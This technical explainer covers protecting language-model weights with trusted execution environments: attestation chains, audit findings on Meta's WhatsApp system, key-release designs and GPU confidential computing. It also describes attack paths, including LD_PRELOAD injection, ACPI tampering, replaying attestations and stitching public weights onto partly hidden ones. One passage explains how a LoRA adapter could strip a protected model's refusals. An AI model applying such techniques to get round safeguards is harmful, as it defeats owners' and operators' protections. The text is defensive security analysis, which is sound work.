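On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor gives the Secure Processor the first pages of the virtual machine. The Secure Processor hashes their contents, along with each page's address and type, into a value called the launch digest. These pages arrive unencrypted, so they can't contain secrets. The digest covers only these first pages, so each boot stage has to check the next.

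Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical guide last updated in October 2026, describes such a chain. Private Processing runs language models on users' messages inside SEV-SNP virtual machines. The launch digest covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small initial file system. The initial file system contains the expected hash of the main file system, which contains a loader that checks the applications and models. Changing any link either makes the next check fail or changes the launch digest.

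Other systems record later stages in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. Each new component c changes the register's value m to

m′ = H(m ‖ H(c)),

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. A malicious component can add further entries after it has loaded, but it can't remove the entry that records its own arrival.

This chain can provide the integrity check for model weights that encryption alone doesn't. If the measured software contains the weights' hash and loads only weights that match it, the host can't secretly substitute a cheaper model or one with a backdoor.

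### The chip's key and the vendor's certificates

Anyone can copy a measurement, so the hardware has to sign it. AMD gives each chip a secret during manufacture, and the Secure Processor combines it with the version numbers of the chip's firmware and microcode to derive a signing key called the VCEK. The derivation is one-way, so old firmware cannot produce the key for a newer version. A signature therefore identifies both the chip and its patch level.

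The verifier still needs to know that the key belongs to a genuine AMD chip. AMD issues a certificate for each VCEK and signs it with the AMD SEV Signing Key, which is itself certified by the AMD Root Key. On Intel processors, an SGX enclave written by Intel checks the processor's report and signs it, and a chain of certificates connects the enclave's key to Intel's root. TDX uses this enclave too, so the attestation of a TDX virtual machine also depends on SGX.

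### One attestation from challenge to acceptance

In Meta's system, the user's phone is the verifier. Before it sends any messages, it has to establish what is running at the other end:

1. The phone sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before, as it opens the connection.
2. Software inside the virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key stays inside.
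3. The software puts the nonce and the evidence about its components into a bundle. It then asks the Secure Processor for a report that includes the launch digest, the firmware versions, the security settings, and hashes of the public key and the bundle.
4. The Secure Processor signs the report with the VCEK. The virtual machine returns it inside the certificate for the encrypted connection.
5. The phone checks that the certificate is properly signed and that the report contains the hash of its public key. Otherwise, an impostor could attach someone else's genuine report to its own connection.
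6. It compares the nonce with the one it sent, which rules out a recording of an earlier attestation.
7. It verifies the report's signature with the VCEK certificate and follows the certificates up to the AMD Root Key, which is built into the app. It also checks that AMD hasn't revoked the intermediate key.
8. It checks that the firmware is recent enough and the security settings are acceptable. AMD publishes minimum versions when it repairs a flaw, as it did in AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*.
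9. It looks for proof that the measured software and the other components appear in a public log kept by Cloudflare, an independent internet company. Entries must not have expired or appear on Meta's revocation list.

If every check succeeds, the phone encrypts its request so that only the holder of the new private key can read it. A model's owner could run the same checks on a customer's machine before sending it the key that decrypts the weights.

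The log contains hashes of the language models, but Meta keeps the models themselves private. An outsider can therefore verify that Meta has registered the model in use, which makes it hard to give one user a secretly altered version. The outsider still can't check whether the registered model contains a backdoor.

### What an accepted report proves

A valid attestation report proves that a chip with a vendor-certified key loaded software with a particular measurement, but not that the software is correct. An approved program with a bug that lets customers read the weights will still pass attestation. The owner therefore has to review the source code and confirm that the measured program was built from it.

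The launch digest also describes the machine only as it was at start-up. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that an attacker who takes over the kernel later could modify programs, swap shared libraries or change settings. A new attestation would repeat the old launch digest, because the hardware doesn't measure the whole machine again.

The report also doesn't cover anything outside the virtual machine it describes. The hypervisor can start a second virtual machine with a different model and no restrictions. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that hides 1% of its computing power in this way. In about 100 days, the hidden share could perform 10²⁴ operations, the stricter limit in a treaty proposed by the research organisation MIRI. A regulator therefore can't use attestation to confirm that no other model is running in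 the building, although a customer can use it to check which model is behind a connection.

The link between an attestation report and an encrypted connection is hard to secure. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of making this link. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), none of them prevented an attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. Meta's system was among those affected.

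An attacker could also have physical access to the genuine chip. Intel (2025) suggests that operators identify the certificates of the machines they control, so that customers know who is responsible for guarding each machine. Meta publishes the identities of its authorised machines in the log.

### What the measurement leaves out

A measurement is complete if it covers everything that can affect how the program behaves. The security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's system before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes two cases in which an attacker could have changed the system's behaviour without changing its measurement.

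The first involved environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. Meta's virtual machine loaded them from a file after the hardware had taken the measurement. A malicious insider could have set one called LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load an extra library into a program, and pointed it at code that copied every message. The attestation would still have been valid. Meta now allows only harmless characters in these settings and rejects dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD.

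The second involved ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor supplied these tables, but the measurement didn't include them. A malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device with permission to read and write any part of memory. The protected machine would then have given that device access to its secrets. Meta replaced the start-up code with a version that checks the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

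The verification had two other flaws. The phone accepted the patch level that the firmware reported about itself, so compromised old firmware could report a false one. The phone now reads the patch level from AMD's signed certificate. The reports also lacked a nonce from the phone, which step 6 above fixes. Without the nonce, an attacker who broke into one virtual machine and stole its connection keys could have replayed its report indefinitely and impersonated Meta's servers from anywhere.

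Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly resolved four. It did not fix the other eight, all minor, and gave a written justification for each. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws were in the implementation, not in the idea of a TEE, but expects other deployments to repeat them.

The same kind of omission could undermine the integrity of model weights. If an unmeasured setting determines which weight file the software loads, the host can choose the model. Gloria Z also warns about hashes that cover the weights but not how the program arranges them. Suppose a hash covers only the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Reading it row by row gives a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), while reading it column by column gives rows (1, 3) and (2, 4). For the input (1, 0), the first table returns (1, 3) and the second returns (1, 2), so two different models share one hash. The measurement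 has to include the layout and the code that interprets it.

### What the vendors promise

In its threat model for SEV-SNP, AMD assumes that the hypervisor, the host's start-up firmware, device drivers, other virtual machines and attached devices are malicious and may work together. AMD trusts its own hardware and firmware and the protected virtual machine. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker who removes the memory chips and analyses them elsewhere, but attacks on the memory connection while the machine is running are out of scope.

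AMD also excludes some software-only attacks. SEV-SNP doesn't specifically prevent side channels in the processor's caches, and it doesn't hide which program is running from someone who studies its memory access patterns. AMD reasons that the data is usually more sensitive than the code's identity. SEV-SNP doesn't guarantee availability either, because a hypervisor can always refuse to run the virtual machine.

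Intel likewise excludes denial of service. The Intel threat model for Linux under TDX adds that the hardware can't protect a virtual machine from attacks through its communication channels with the host, so the guest software has to treat everything it receives through them as hostile.

Intel promises only limited protection against physical attacks. The Intel white paper on TDX mentions some defence against people who capture, modify or move data on the memory connection, but none against replay. The more cautious 2026 paper rates protection of secrecy against physical attackers as partial in both modes, with and without checksums, because secrecy holds only if the attackers see each ciphertext once. It rates protection of integrity as partial with checksums and absent without them. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe the mode without checksums as TDX's default.

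Both companies have kept to these limits when researchers attacked the connection between processor and memory. In October 2025, Intel announced that it would not register such attacks as vulnerabilities in SGX. AMD announced no fixes in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes these attacks. AMD sometimes goes further than it promised. For example, it released updates for a flaw that let attackers with physical access run their own code on the Secure Processor, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places that attack outside the threat model too.

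Arm licenses its designs to other companies, which build the chips and decide how strongly to protect external memory. An owner who relies on CCA therefore needs to know the threat model of the specific chip as well as Arm's.

These exclusions matter most for the most valuable models. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), RAND's study of weight theft calls for TEEs with protection against physical attacks at its two highest security levels. Intel's and AMD's server TEEs don't fully provide that protection. A cloud company can partly make up for this with guards, cameras and locked cages, but such measures don't protect the model from a customer who runs it in their own building and controls the security there.

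### Trust in the vendor's keys

Every check in an attestation depends on the vendor's root key. Someone who extracts the signing key from a single chip can produce valid reports for any measurement without running the measured software or owning a TEE. Someone who can certify new keys can do the same without extracting a key from a chip. In either case, the owner of the weights would see a valid attestation and send the decryption key to an ordinary computer.

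A verifier can limit the damage from a stolen chip key by accepting only chips on a published list and rejecting revoked certificates. Neither measure helps against a vendor that cooperates with the attacker or is forced to. Gloria Z considers this a realistic danger when the adversary is a state, and doubts that countries would accept a treaty whose verification depended entirely on chip companies based in one of those countries.

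Outsiders can inspect a measured program's source code, but they can't easily inspect a finished processor or find out who had access to its secret during manufacture. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra make part of the hardware reviewable. Another proposal is to derive a chip's identity from tiny physical variations that arise in production, so that the manufacturer doesn't have to generate and install the secret.

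## Running a model from encrypted weights on protected CPUs and GPUs

Attestation lets a model's owner check which program will receive the decryption key before sending it, an arrangement known as key release. The customer can store the encrypted weights anywhere, but only an approved program inside a TEE can decrypt them.

Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic published a design for such a system in June 2025. The design serves three parties that don't have to trust one another: the model's owner, the provider whose machines run the model, and the users who send it their data. A customer that runs the model on its own premises is both provider and user.

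### One deployment from encryption to answers

Suppose an owner wants to run a large language model on a customer's server, which has an Intel or AMD processor and Nvidia GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, combined with the way Nvidia's GPUs join a TEE, leads to these steps:

1. The owner and the customer agree on a program, the loader, that will decrypt the weights and run the model. Both review its source code and record its measurement. The loader contains no secrets, because anyone who has the file can take it apart.
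2. The owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays in a key service. The encrypted weights and the encrypted data key can go into ordinary cloud storage.
3. The customer's server starts the loader in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine. The hardware measures the software as it loads.
4. Software in the virtual machine requests an attestation report from each GPU and checks it. The two sides also agree on keys to encrypt the traffic between them.
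5. The loader creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. It sends the key service the encrypted data key and an attestation report that contains the new public key.
6. The key service verifies the report and compares the measurement with its policy. If the policy allows it, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the loader's public key and sends it back.
7. The loader decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them into protected memory.
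8. From then on, the loader accepts only inputs and returns only outputs. Users can check the loader's attestation and encrypt their inputs to it, so the provider can't read those either.

An accelerator that communicated directly with the key service could make the processor's TEE unnecessary, because the processor would only pass along encrypted data that it couldn't read. Nvidia's GPUs, however, need a confidential virtual machine on the processor.

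Building the loader requires as much care as running it. If the owner builds it alone, users can't be sure it doesn't copy their data, and if the provider builds it, the owner can't be sure it doesn't copy the weights. To confirm that the finished program matches the reviewed source code, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which every party compiles the same code and should get exactly the same file. They also recommend including as little outside software as possible, since a flaw in any library could give an attacker access to the decrypted weights.

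Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a version with a particularly small loader. Most of the software that serves the model stays outside the protected area, where engineers can change it often without affecting security. This software sends work to the loader as if the loader were a GPU. The loader runs only programs signed by a build server, which checks that several engineers have reviewed the code.

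Anthropic's version gives less protection than the full design. Not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, so Anthropic relies on the hypervisor to isolate the loader, and on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. That may be acceptable in a data centre run by a trusted company, but not at the site of a customer who might want to copy the model.

### Where the key service runs

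Whoever controls the key service can decrypt the weights without attacking a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Easy to set up, and some services can already check attestations | The provider, or someone who takes over the owner's cloud account, could change the policy and decrypt the weights |
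| A machine that belongs to the owner | The provider can't change the policy | The owner has to build a secure service, check attestations correctly and protect a connection over the internet |
| The TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the TEE | The service is still hard to build, and some TEEs have nowhere to keep a key when they shut down |

The most convenient option can fail if an attacker steals an administrator's password. The attacker can then log in to the owner's cloud account, find the encrypted weights in storage, add themselves to the list of approved recipients and request the key, all without breaking the TEE.

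RAND's two highest security levels in effect require the last option, because they call for keys that a TEE generates and keeps. But an owner who wants to control how a customer uses the model may prefer to run the key service on its own machine, where it can refuse the next request. A key service inside the customer's server would follow its built-in rules, so the owner could intervene only if those rules required the owner's approval.

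The policy also needs regular maintenance. If the owner replaces a flawed loader but the key service still accepts the old loader's measurement, an attacker can start the old loader, pass attestation, receive the key and exploit the flaw. The policy has to reject any loader running in a debug mode as well, because debug modes let the host watch the program.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when an approved machine needs to load the weights.

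### Which step stops which kind of tampering

A thief who copies the files from storage gets only encrypted weights, and the key service releases the key only to approved programs. This protection fails if an unencrypted copy exists elsewhere. Weights normally come out of training unencrypted, so the owner has to guard or destroy that copy, or train the model inside a TEE. A thief can also keep the encrypted copy for years, hoping the key leaks. If the thief also recorded the key release, a future quantum computer might recover the data key from it, depending on the encryption method.

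A bug in the loader could still let an attacker send the decrypted weights out. Anthropic is considering a limit on how fast data can leave servers that hold readable weights. A model with 405 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 810 gigabytes. Sending it out at one megabyte per second would take more than nine days, which would give the owner time to notice. The limit is most useful where the attacker doesn't control the network, because a customer who controls the network could remove any limit outside the TEE.

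Fine-tuning requires a program that can read or change the weights. This design allows only approved code to do so, which prevents fine-tuning only if that code has no training function and cannot export the weights. The June 2025 design covers only running a model, so an owner who also wants to offer fine-tuning has to decide separately what customers may do. In Anthropic's version, the owner has to examine every signed program as well as the loader, because a program could export a table of weights by returning it as an "answer".

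A loader without a training function could still allow tampering if it accepted add-on weights, such as LoRA adapters. If the owner's model was derived from a public one, a customer could train an adapter on the public model to remove refusals and then attach it to the protected model. The original weights would stay secret and unchanged, but the model would behave differently. The loader should therefore accept only add-ons signed by the owner.

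Attesting the loader doesn't show which model is running, because the same loader works with many models and its measurement doesn't identify the weights. A provider could encrypt a cheaper model with its own key and run it in the approved loader, and the attestation would still pass users' checks. To prevent this, the loader has to hash the weights and include the hash in the attestation, and users have to know which hash to expect.

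With authenticated encryption, decryption fails if anyone has altered the stored weights. But a provider could still load an older version encrypted with the same key, such as one with weaker safeguards. The owner can prevent this by encrypting each version with a new key and refusing to release the old keys.

The key service also controls who can run the model, but only when the model starts. A server that has already loaded the weights can keep running the model after the owner withdraws permission. To make the withdrawal take effect sooner, the loader has to request a signed renewal at regular intervals and erase the weights if none arrives. The host can't forge a renewal, and if it blocks one, the loader erases the weights.

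The loader could also limit the number of queries. Unlike an obfuscated program, it can keep its counter in protected memory, where the host's software can't change it. Restarting the machine would reset the counter, but it would also require another key release, which the owner could refuse. A physical attacker could still roll back the counter by restoring an old value in memory, since server TEEs don't guarantee freshness.

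Anthropic is also considering a loader that runs the model only on requests signed by a safety classifier, a program that looks for harmful requests. Customers therefore couldn't bypass this filter as they can with an ordinary copy of a model. If the classifier also ran inside the customer's TEE, the owner could enforce its rules without seeing the requests. Customers could still train an imitation on the model's answers, as with any model they can query.

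### How Nvidia's GPUs join the TEE

Large language models normally run on GPUs, which have their own processors and memory. Nvidia's H100, from the Hopper generation, was its first GPU with full support for confidential computing, and the newer Blackwell generation supports it too. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how such a GPU works with a confidential virtual machine that uses Intel TDX or AMD's technology.

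The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through an area of ordinary memory called a bounce buffer. The virtual machine encrypts the weights with AES-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption, and writes them to the buffer. The GPU copies the encrypted data over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices, then checks and decrypts it. Outputs return the same way. The host can see the buffer, but it contains only encrypted data.

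Both sides count the messages and use the count in the encryption. If an attacker resends an old message, the count no longer matches and decryption fails. This connection is therefore protected against replay, unlike the main memory of current servers.

Nvidia and the processor makers are also working on a faster method that lets the GPU access the virtual machine's memory directly, with encryption built into the PCIe connection. Both the CPU and the GPU must support it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's driver version 590 still supported only bounce buffers on both generations. Linux added initial support for the new method in February 2026.

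Nvidia builds a secret identity key into each GPU. The GPU derives a second key from this key and measurements of its firmware, then signs attestation reports with the second key. A report can hold up to 64 measurements of firmware and settings. The verifier compares these measurements with reference values from Nvidia and uses an online Nvidia service to check whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

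The GPU's report identifies its firmware and configuration but not the language model, so the loader still has to check the weights. The loader must also require a valid GPU report. According to Nvidia's August 2025 release notes (Nvidia (2025)), the driver won't run work until someone marks the GPU as ready, but a user can do that by hand without checking the report. In developer mode, the GPU is already marked as ready. The owner needs to confirm that the approved software checks the report and rejects GPUs in developer mode.

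Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers (small circuit boards that tap a connection) among Nvidia's goals for both PCIe and main memory. Nvidia controls only the PCIe protection, while main memory protection depends on Intel or AMD, and neither fully defends against such attacks. The decrypted weights pass through the virtual machine's main memory on their way to the GPU, so the GPU's security can't make up for weak memory protection in the processor.

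### Links between GPUs and the memory inside them

Models too large for one GPU run on several, connected by Nvidia's NVLink. On its Hopper GPUs, Nvidia offers a mode that assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential virtual machine. This mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic from one GPU to another. Gu and colleagues attribute this omission to concerns about speed. While the model runs, the weights mostly stay on their GPUs and intermediate values travel over the links. Someone who tapped the links could collect those values, which reveal much more about the individual layers than the model's final outputs do.

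Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur described an eight-GPU configuration in August 2025, but Nvidia's release notes from the same month still allowed only one B200, a Blackwell model, per confidential virtual machine. By 2026, Asad and Grunseid could benchmark eight B200s with encrypted links in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

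Sources disagree about whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. The H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU. Nvidia doesn't encrypt HBM on the H100, reasoning that common tools such as interposers can't reach inside the package. Instead, the GPU uses access controls to stop the host's software from reading the protected area.

Sources conflict on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) says that the B100 does, but Tinfoil (2026), in an explanation that includes Blackwell, lists HBM among the parts that stay unencrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for encrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories" but don't say whether this means the stored contents or only the data that enters and leaves.

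Nvidia states in its release notes that another Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts its traffic with external memory, but does not say the same about the B200. The difference makes sense if Nvidia encrypts memory traffic only where an attacker could easily reach the connection.

| GPU | Data between processor and GPU | Data between GPUs | The GPU's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | Encrypted | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Unencrypted |
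| B200 (Blackwell) | Encrypted | Encrypted | Not established by Nvidia's documents |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Encrypted | Not applicable in the single-GPU mode | Encrypted |

Until Nvidia states otherwise, an owner should assume that the weights are readable in a B200's memory. Extracting them would still be difficult, since Gu and colleagues point out that opening a GPU package to probe the memory could easily destroy the chip. But Nvidia does not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

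### A security study of the H100

Much of Nvidia's system is secret, which makes its security hard to verify. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University therefore reconstructed how it works from Nvidia's patents, public driver code and experiments on a server with H100s and AMD processors. They modified the open parts of the driver to record what it sent, and replaced some software libraries to observe the closed parts indirectly.

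Gu and colleagues tested the firewall that blocks the host from the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that set how the GPU works. Their program tried to read about 4.2 million positions. With confidential computing off, 7.94% returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 positions) when it was on. They couldn't determine what all 1,042 do and asked Nvidia to document them.

They then examined six ways in which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. The most serious confirmed problem concerns commands to the processor that manages the GPU. The driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the surrounding information, such as the command's place in the queue, readable. A malicious host could follow the GPU's activity and change the markers that show which command comes next, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands.

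Timing reveals information too. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 small memory transfers through the same processor and found that transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. An observer could therefore estimate the size of a transfer without decrypting it.

Another problem affects the erasure of GPU memory. The driver signs the commands that overwrite old data, so the host can't change them, but it doesn't encrypt them. The GPU's completion signal has no protection. A malicious host might be able to forge it and make the driver treat memory as erased before it is.

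None of these findings exposed a model's weights. However, the weights travel through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs, and the relevant parts of it are closed source. Gu and colleagues could see CUDA obtain encryption keys but couldn't confirm how it protected each kind of data. On the B200, large transfers from the GPU to the processor do seem to be encrypted. Asad and Grunseid later recorded 17,505 calls to a decryption function, covering 8.44 gibibytes in total, while 8.25 gibibytes of data moved in that direction.

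Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to Nvidia. They recommended encrypting the information around each command and making transfers of different sizes take similar amounts of time. Their tests covered a single H100, so they provide little evidence of how well the encrypted links between Blackwell GPUs work.

### What the protection costs

Functional encryption took hours to run a network with 42 weights, while TEEs usually slow a large language model by a few per cent. Chrapek and colleagues tested Intel processors and an H100 with and without protection. Asad and Grunseid ran the same test on B200s, changing only the confidential-computing settings between runs.

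| Hardware | Model | Load | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon Gold 6530 with SGX | Llama2 7B | Batches of 1 and 6 | 4.8–6.2% |
| Intel Xeon Gold 6530 with TDX | Llama2 7B | Batches of 1 and 6 | 5.5–10.7% |
| One H100 | Llama2 7B | Range of batch sizes and input lengths | 4.4–7.5% |
| One B200, unmodified software | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 simultaneous requests | 34–39% |
| One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 simultaneous requests | Less than 1% |
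| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 32 simultaneous requests | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 32 simultaneous requests | 3.6% |
| Eight B200s, training | Two models with 41 and about 43 billion weights | Not stated | 10–13% |

The H100's slowdown shrank as batches and inputs grew. Once the weights are in its memory, the GPU computes at its normal speed, and most of the extra time goes into sending it work. With larger batches, the GPU does more computation for each instruction it receives.

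Asad and Grunseid measured this delay. Giving a B200 one piece of work took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12. vLLM, a widely used program, sends the GPU about 185 pieces of work for each step in which it generates tokens, so the added time should be about 2.2 milliseconds per step. In a test with the model Qwen3.5-9B and a batch of eight, each step took 6.79 milliseconds with protection and 4.51 without, a difference of 2.28.

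The losses of 34% to 39% have a related cause. Normally, the software copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one. With protection on, the unmodified software waits for each copy to finish, leaving the GPU idle. Moving the copy to a separate worker and combining many instructions into one removes nearly all of this delay. The low figures therefore apply to carefully configured systems, and an owner who only switches protection on may see much larger losses.

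Encrypting the links between GPUs causes a slowdown that better software can't entirely remove. Encryption reduced the speed of transfers between B200s by 10% to 18% and made small writes take about four times as long. Splitting MiniMax-M2.7 across four GPUs instead of eight reduced the traffic and still achieved 94% of the throughput. The loss also depends on the length of the answers. With inputs of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, it was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens but only a few per cent for answers of 2,048.

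Loading the weights takes longer too. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, protected transfers to a GPU ran at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second, compared with about 52 without protection. At those speeds, transferring 100 gigabytes takes 10 to 29 seconds instead of 2. This delay occurs only when the model starts. Their results don't include the time needed for attestation or for starting the virtual machine.

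Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, tested speed but not security. Nvidia, which sells the GPUs, also reports speed losses in the low single digits of percent for well-configured systems. Chrapek and colleagues mostly measured CPUs, and they received hardware and funding from Intel.

For small models, a protected CPU can be cheaper than a protected GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that generating text with Llama2 7B cost up to twice as much per token on an H100 as on an Intel CPU when batches were small, but about the same at a batch size of 128. CPUs become less attractive when a model is too big for the memory attached to one chip. Spreading the work across two CPUs raised TDX's slowdown to between 12% and 24%, and SGX's to as much as 230%.

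### What is already in use

The hardware is commercially available. When Chrapek and colleagues ran their tests, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud already rented out H100s with confidential computing in production. Nvidia's release notes list the single-GPU mode for the B200 as generally available from August 2025.

A narrower use of this hardware is to keep weights hidden from its operators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three settings: a large cloud provider, a smaller provider closer to users that can answer faster, and the customer's own premises. The same software could work in all three, but the physical risks are greatest on the customer's premises.

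Meta's Private Processing, the WhatsApp system described earlier, shows that a company can run language models inside TEEs for a public service, but it is designed to keep users' messages from Meta, not to protect Meta's weights from another company. Anthropic designed its system partly to protect weights, but in June 2025 it described the work as early research and said it was too soon to predict which features it might offer.

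Memory is another limit for the largest models. Asad and Grunseid found that each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a server with eight of them has about 1.5 terabytes. A model with two trillion weights needs 2 terabytes even at one byte per weight, so it would have to run on several servers, and protecting the traffic between servers is harder than protecting the links inside one. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a larger system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into a single protected area.

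Many customers own GPUs that can't join a TEE this way. Chrapek and colleagues note that Nvidia doesn't support confidential computing on older models such as the A100. A customer with one of these GPUs could keep the weights encrypted on disk and in the CPU's protected memory, but the weights would be exposed as soon as the loader sent them to the GPU.

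## Splitting a model between an enclave and an ordinary processor

If a device's GPU can't join a TEE, the owner can split the model, keeping the secret part in the TEE and running most of the computation on the GPU. Running everything in the TEE is often impractical because TEEs on phones and desktop computers are small and slow. When Tramèr and Boneh (2018) built *Slalom*, one of the first systems to split models this way, Intel's processors reserved only 128 megabytes for enclaves. A model with 8 billion two-byte weights takes up 16 gigabytes. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) ran three image classifiers on a desktop computer, whose GPU processed 37 to 76 times as many images per second as its SGX enclave. Some researchers still try to protect the whole model on a phone, as Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) do in *TZ-LLM* with Arm's TrustZone.

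Splitting can save much time because neural networks spend most of their running time multiplying by tables of weights. In VGG16, a common image classifier, activation functions and other non-linear steps take only about 1.5% of the computation. The TEE can do those steps and leave the multiplications to the GPU, but the device's owner can read everything the GPU holds.

### Masking the input of one layer

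Slalom hides the data that the GPU works on. Suppose a layer has to compute Wx. While the enclave is idle, it picks a random list of numbers r and computes Wr. When an input x arrives, it sends the GPU x + r. The GPU returns W(x + r), and the enclave subtracts Wr:

W(x + r) − Wr = Wx.

In a small example, W has rows (2, −1) and (1, 3), the input is x = (3, 1), and the mask is r = (10, 7). All arithmetic is modulo 11.

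| Step | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave prepares in advance | Wr | (2, 9) |
| Enclave sends | x + r | (2, 8) |
| GPU returns | W(x + r) | (7, 4) |
| Enclave subtracts | W(x + r) − Wr | (5, 6), which is Wx |

Every value of x + r is equally likely whatever x is, so x + r reveals nothing about the input to the GPU, provided that the enclave uses each mask r only once. Preparing Wr takes as much work as computing Wx directly, so the method only shifts that work to quieter times.

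The enclave also has to check the GPU's answer. Slalom uses a method that Freivalds published in 1977. The enclave picks a secret random list s and computes t = Wᵀs once, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. For each answer y, it checks whether s·y = t·x. In the example, s = (4, 7) gives t = (4, 6), and both sides equal 7. If the GPU had returned an answer that unmasked to (5, 7), the left side would have been 3. With the prime that Slalom uses, 2²⁴ − 3, a wrong answer passes about once in 17 million attempts if s can take any value. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the check needs 1,536 multiplications, while recomputing the layer would need 589,824.

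Slalom processed images 6 to 20 times as fast as an enclave working alone when it used only the check, and 4 to 11 times as fast when it also used masking. But the GPU needs W in readable form, so Slalom doesn't keep the weights secret from whoever controls the GPU. Tramèr and Boneh designed it for services in which the server already has the model and the user wants private and correct answers.

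### Why the weights are harder to hide

Masking W as well would hide it from the GPU but save the enclave no work. The enclave would give the GPU W + R, where R is a table of random numbers, and subtract Rx from the result. It can compute Wr in advance because it chooses r, but it can't compute Rx until it knows x. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that computing Rx takes as much work as computing Wx.

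Designers have tried two cheaper approaches. One keeps a few layers or weights inside the TEE and leaves the rest readable. The other gives the GPU weights with a disguise that the TEE can undo quickly. Each row of W holds one neuron's incoming weights, and most disguises combine four operations on these rows:

| Disguise | How the TEE recovers Wx | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the rows | Puts the results back in order | Every row, in a different place |
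| Multiplying each row by a secret number | Divides each result by that number | The proportions between the weights in a row |
| Changing a small share of the weights | Computes the effect of those changes and subtracts it | Most of the weights |
| Adding a low-rank mask ABᵀ, where A and B are narrow tables | Computes A(Bᵀx) and subtracts it | Everything outside the few directions that the mask affects |

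The TEE must also mask the inputs or keep the true outputs private because, as in the inner-product scheme, anyone with enough pairs of x and Wx can work out W, however it is disguised.

### How public models fill in the hidden part

Zhang and colleagues tested five such systems against an attacker who can download public models. Companies often build a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which changes most weights only slightly. The attacker identifies the public model, replaces its weights with the private ones exposed on the GPU, and keeps the public weights where the private ones are hidden. The attacker then queries the protected model for labels and uses them to train the combined model. In the tests, the attacker made fewer queries than 1% of the number of examples in the original training set.

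The table gives the stolen model's accuracy for ResNet18, a network that here sorts photographs into 100 classes. The last column is an average over 12 combinations of model and data, with each result compared to that of an attacker who has only black-box access.

| System | What the TEE protects | Accuracy of the stolen ResNet18 | Average accuracy relative to black-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
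| No protection | Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28 times |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 70.1% | 3.92 times |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 78.0% | 4.03 times |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights and the activation functions | 74.8% | 3.91 times |
| Soter | A random 20% of layers, with the others scaled | 79.3% | 3.76 times |
| ShadowNet | The activation functions, with the other layers disguised | 78.5% | 4.28 times |
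| TEESlice | Everything trained on private data | 10.9% | 1.23 times |
| Whole model in the TEE | Everything | 15.4% | 1.00 times |

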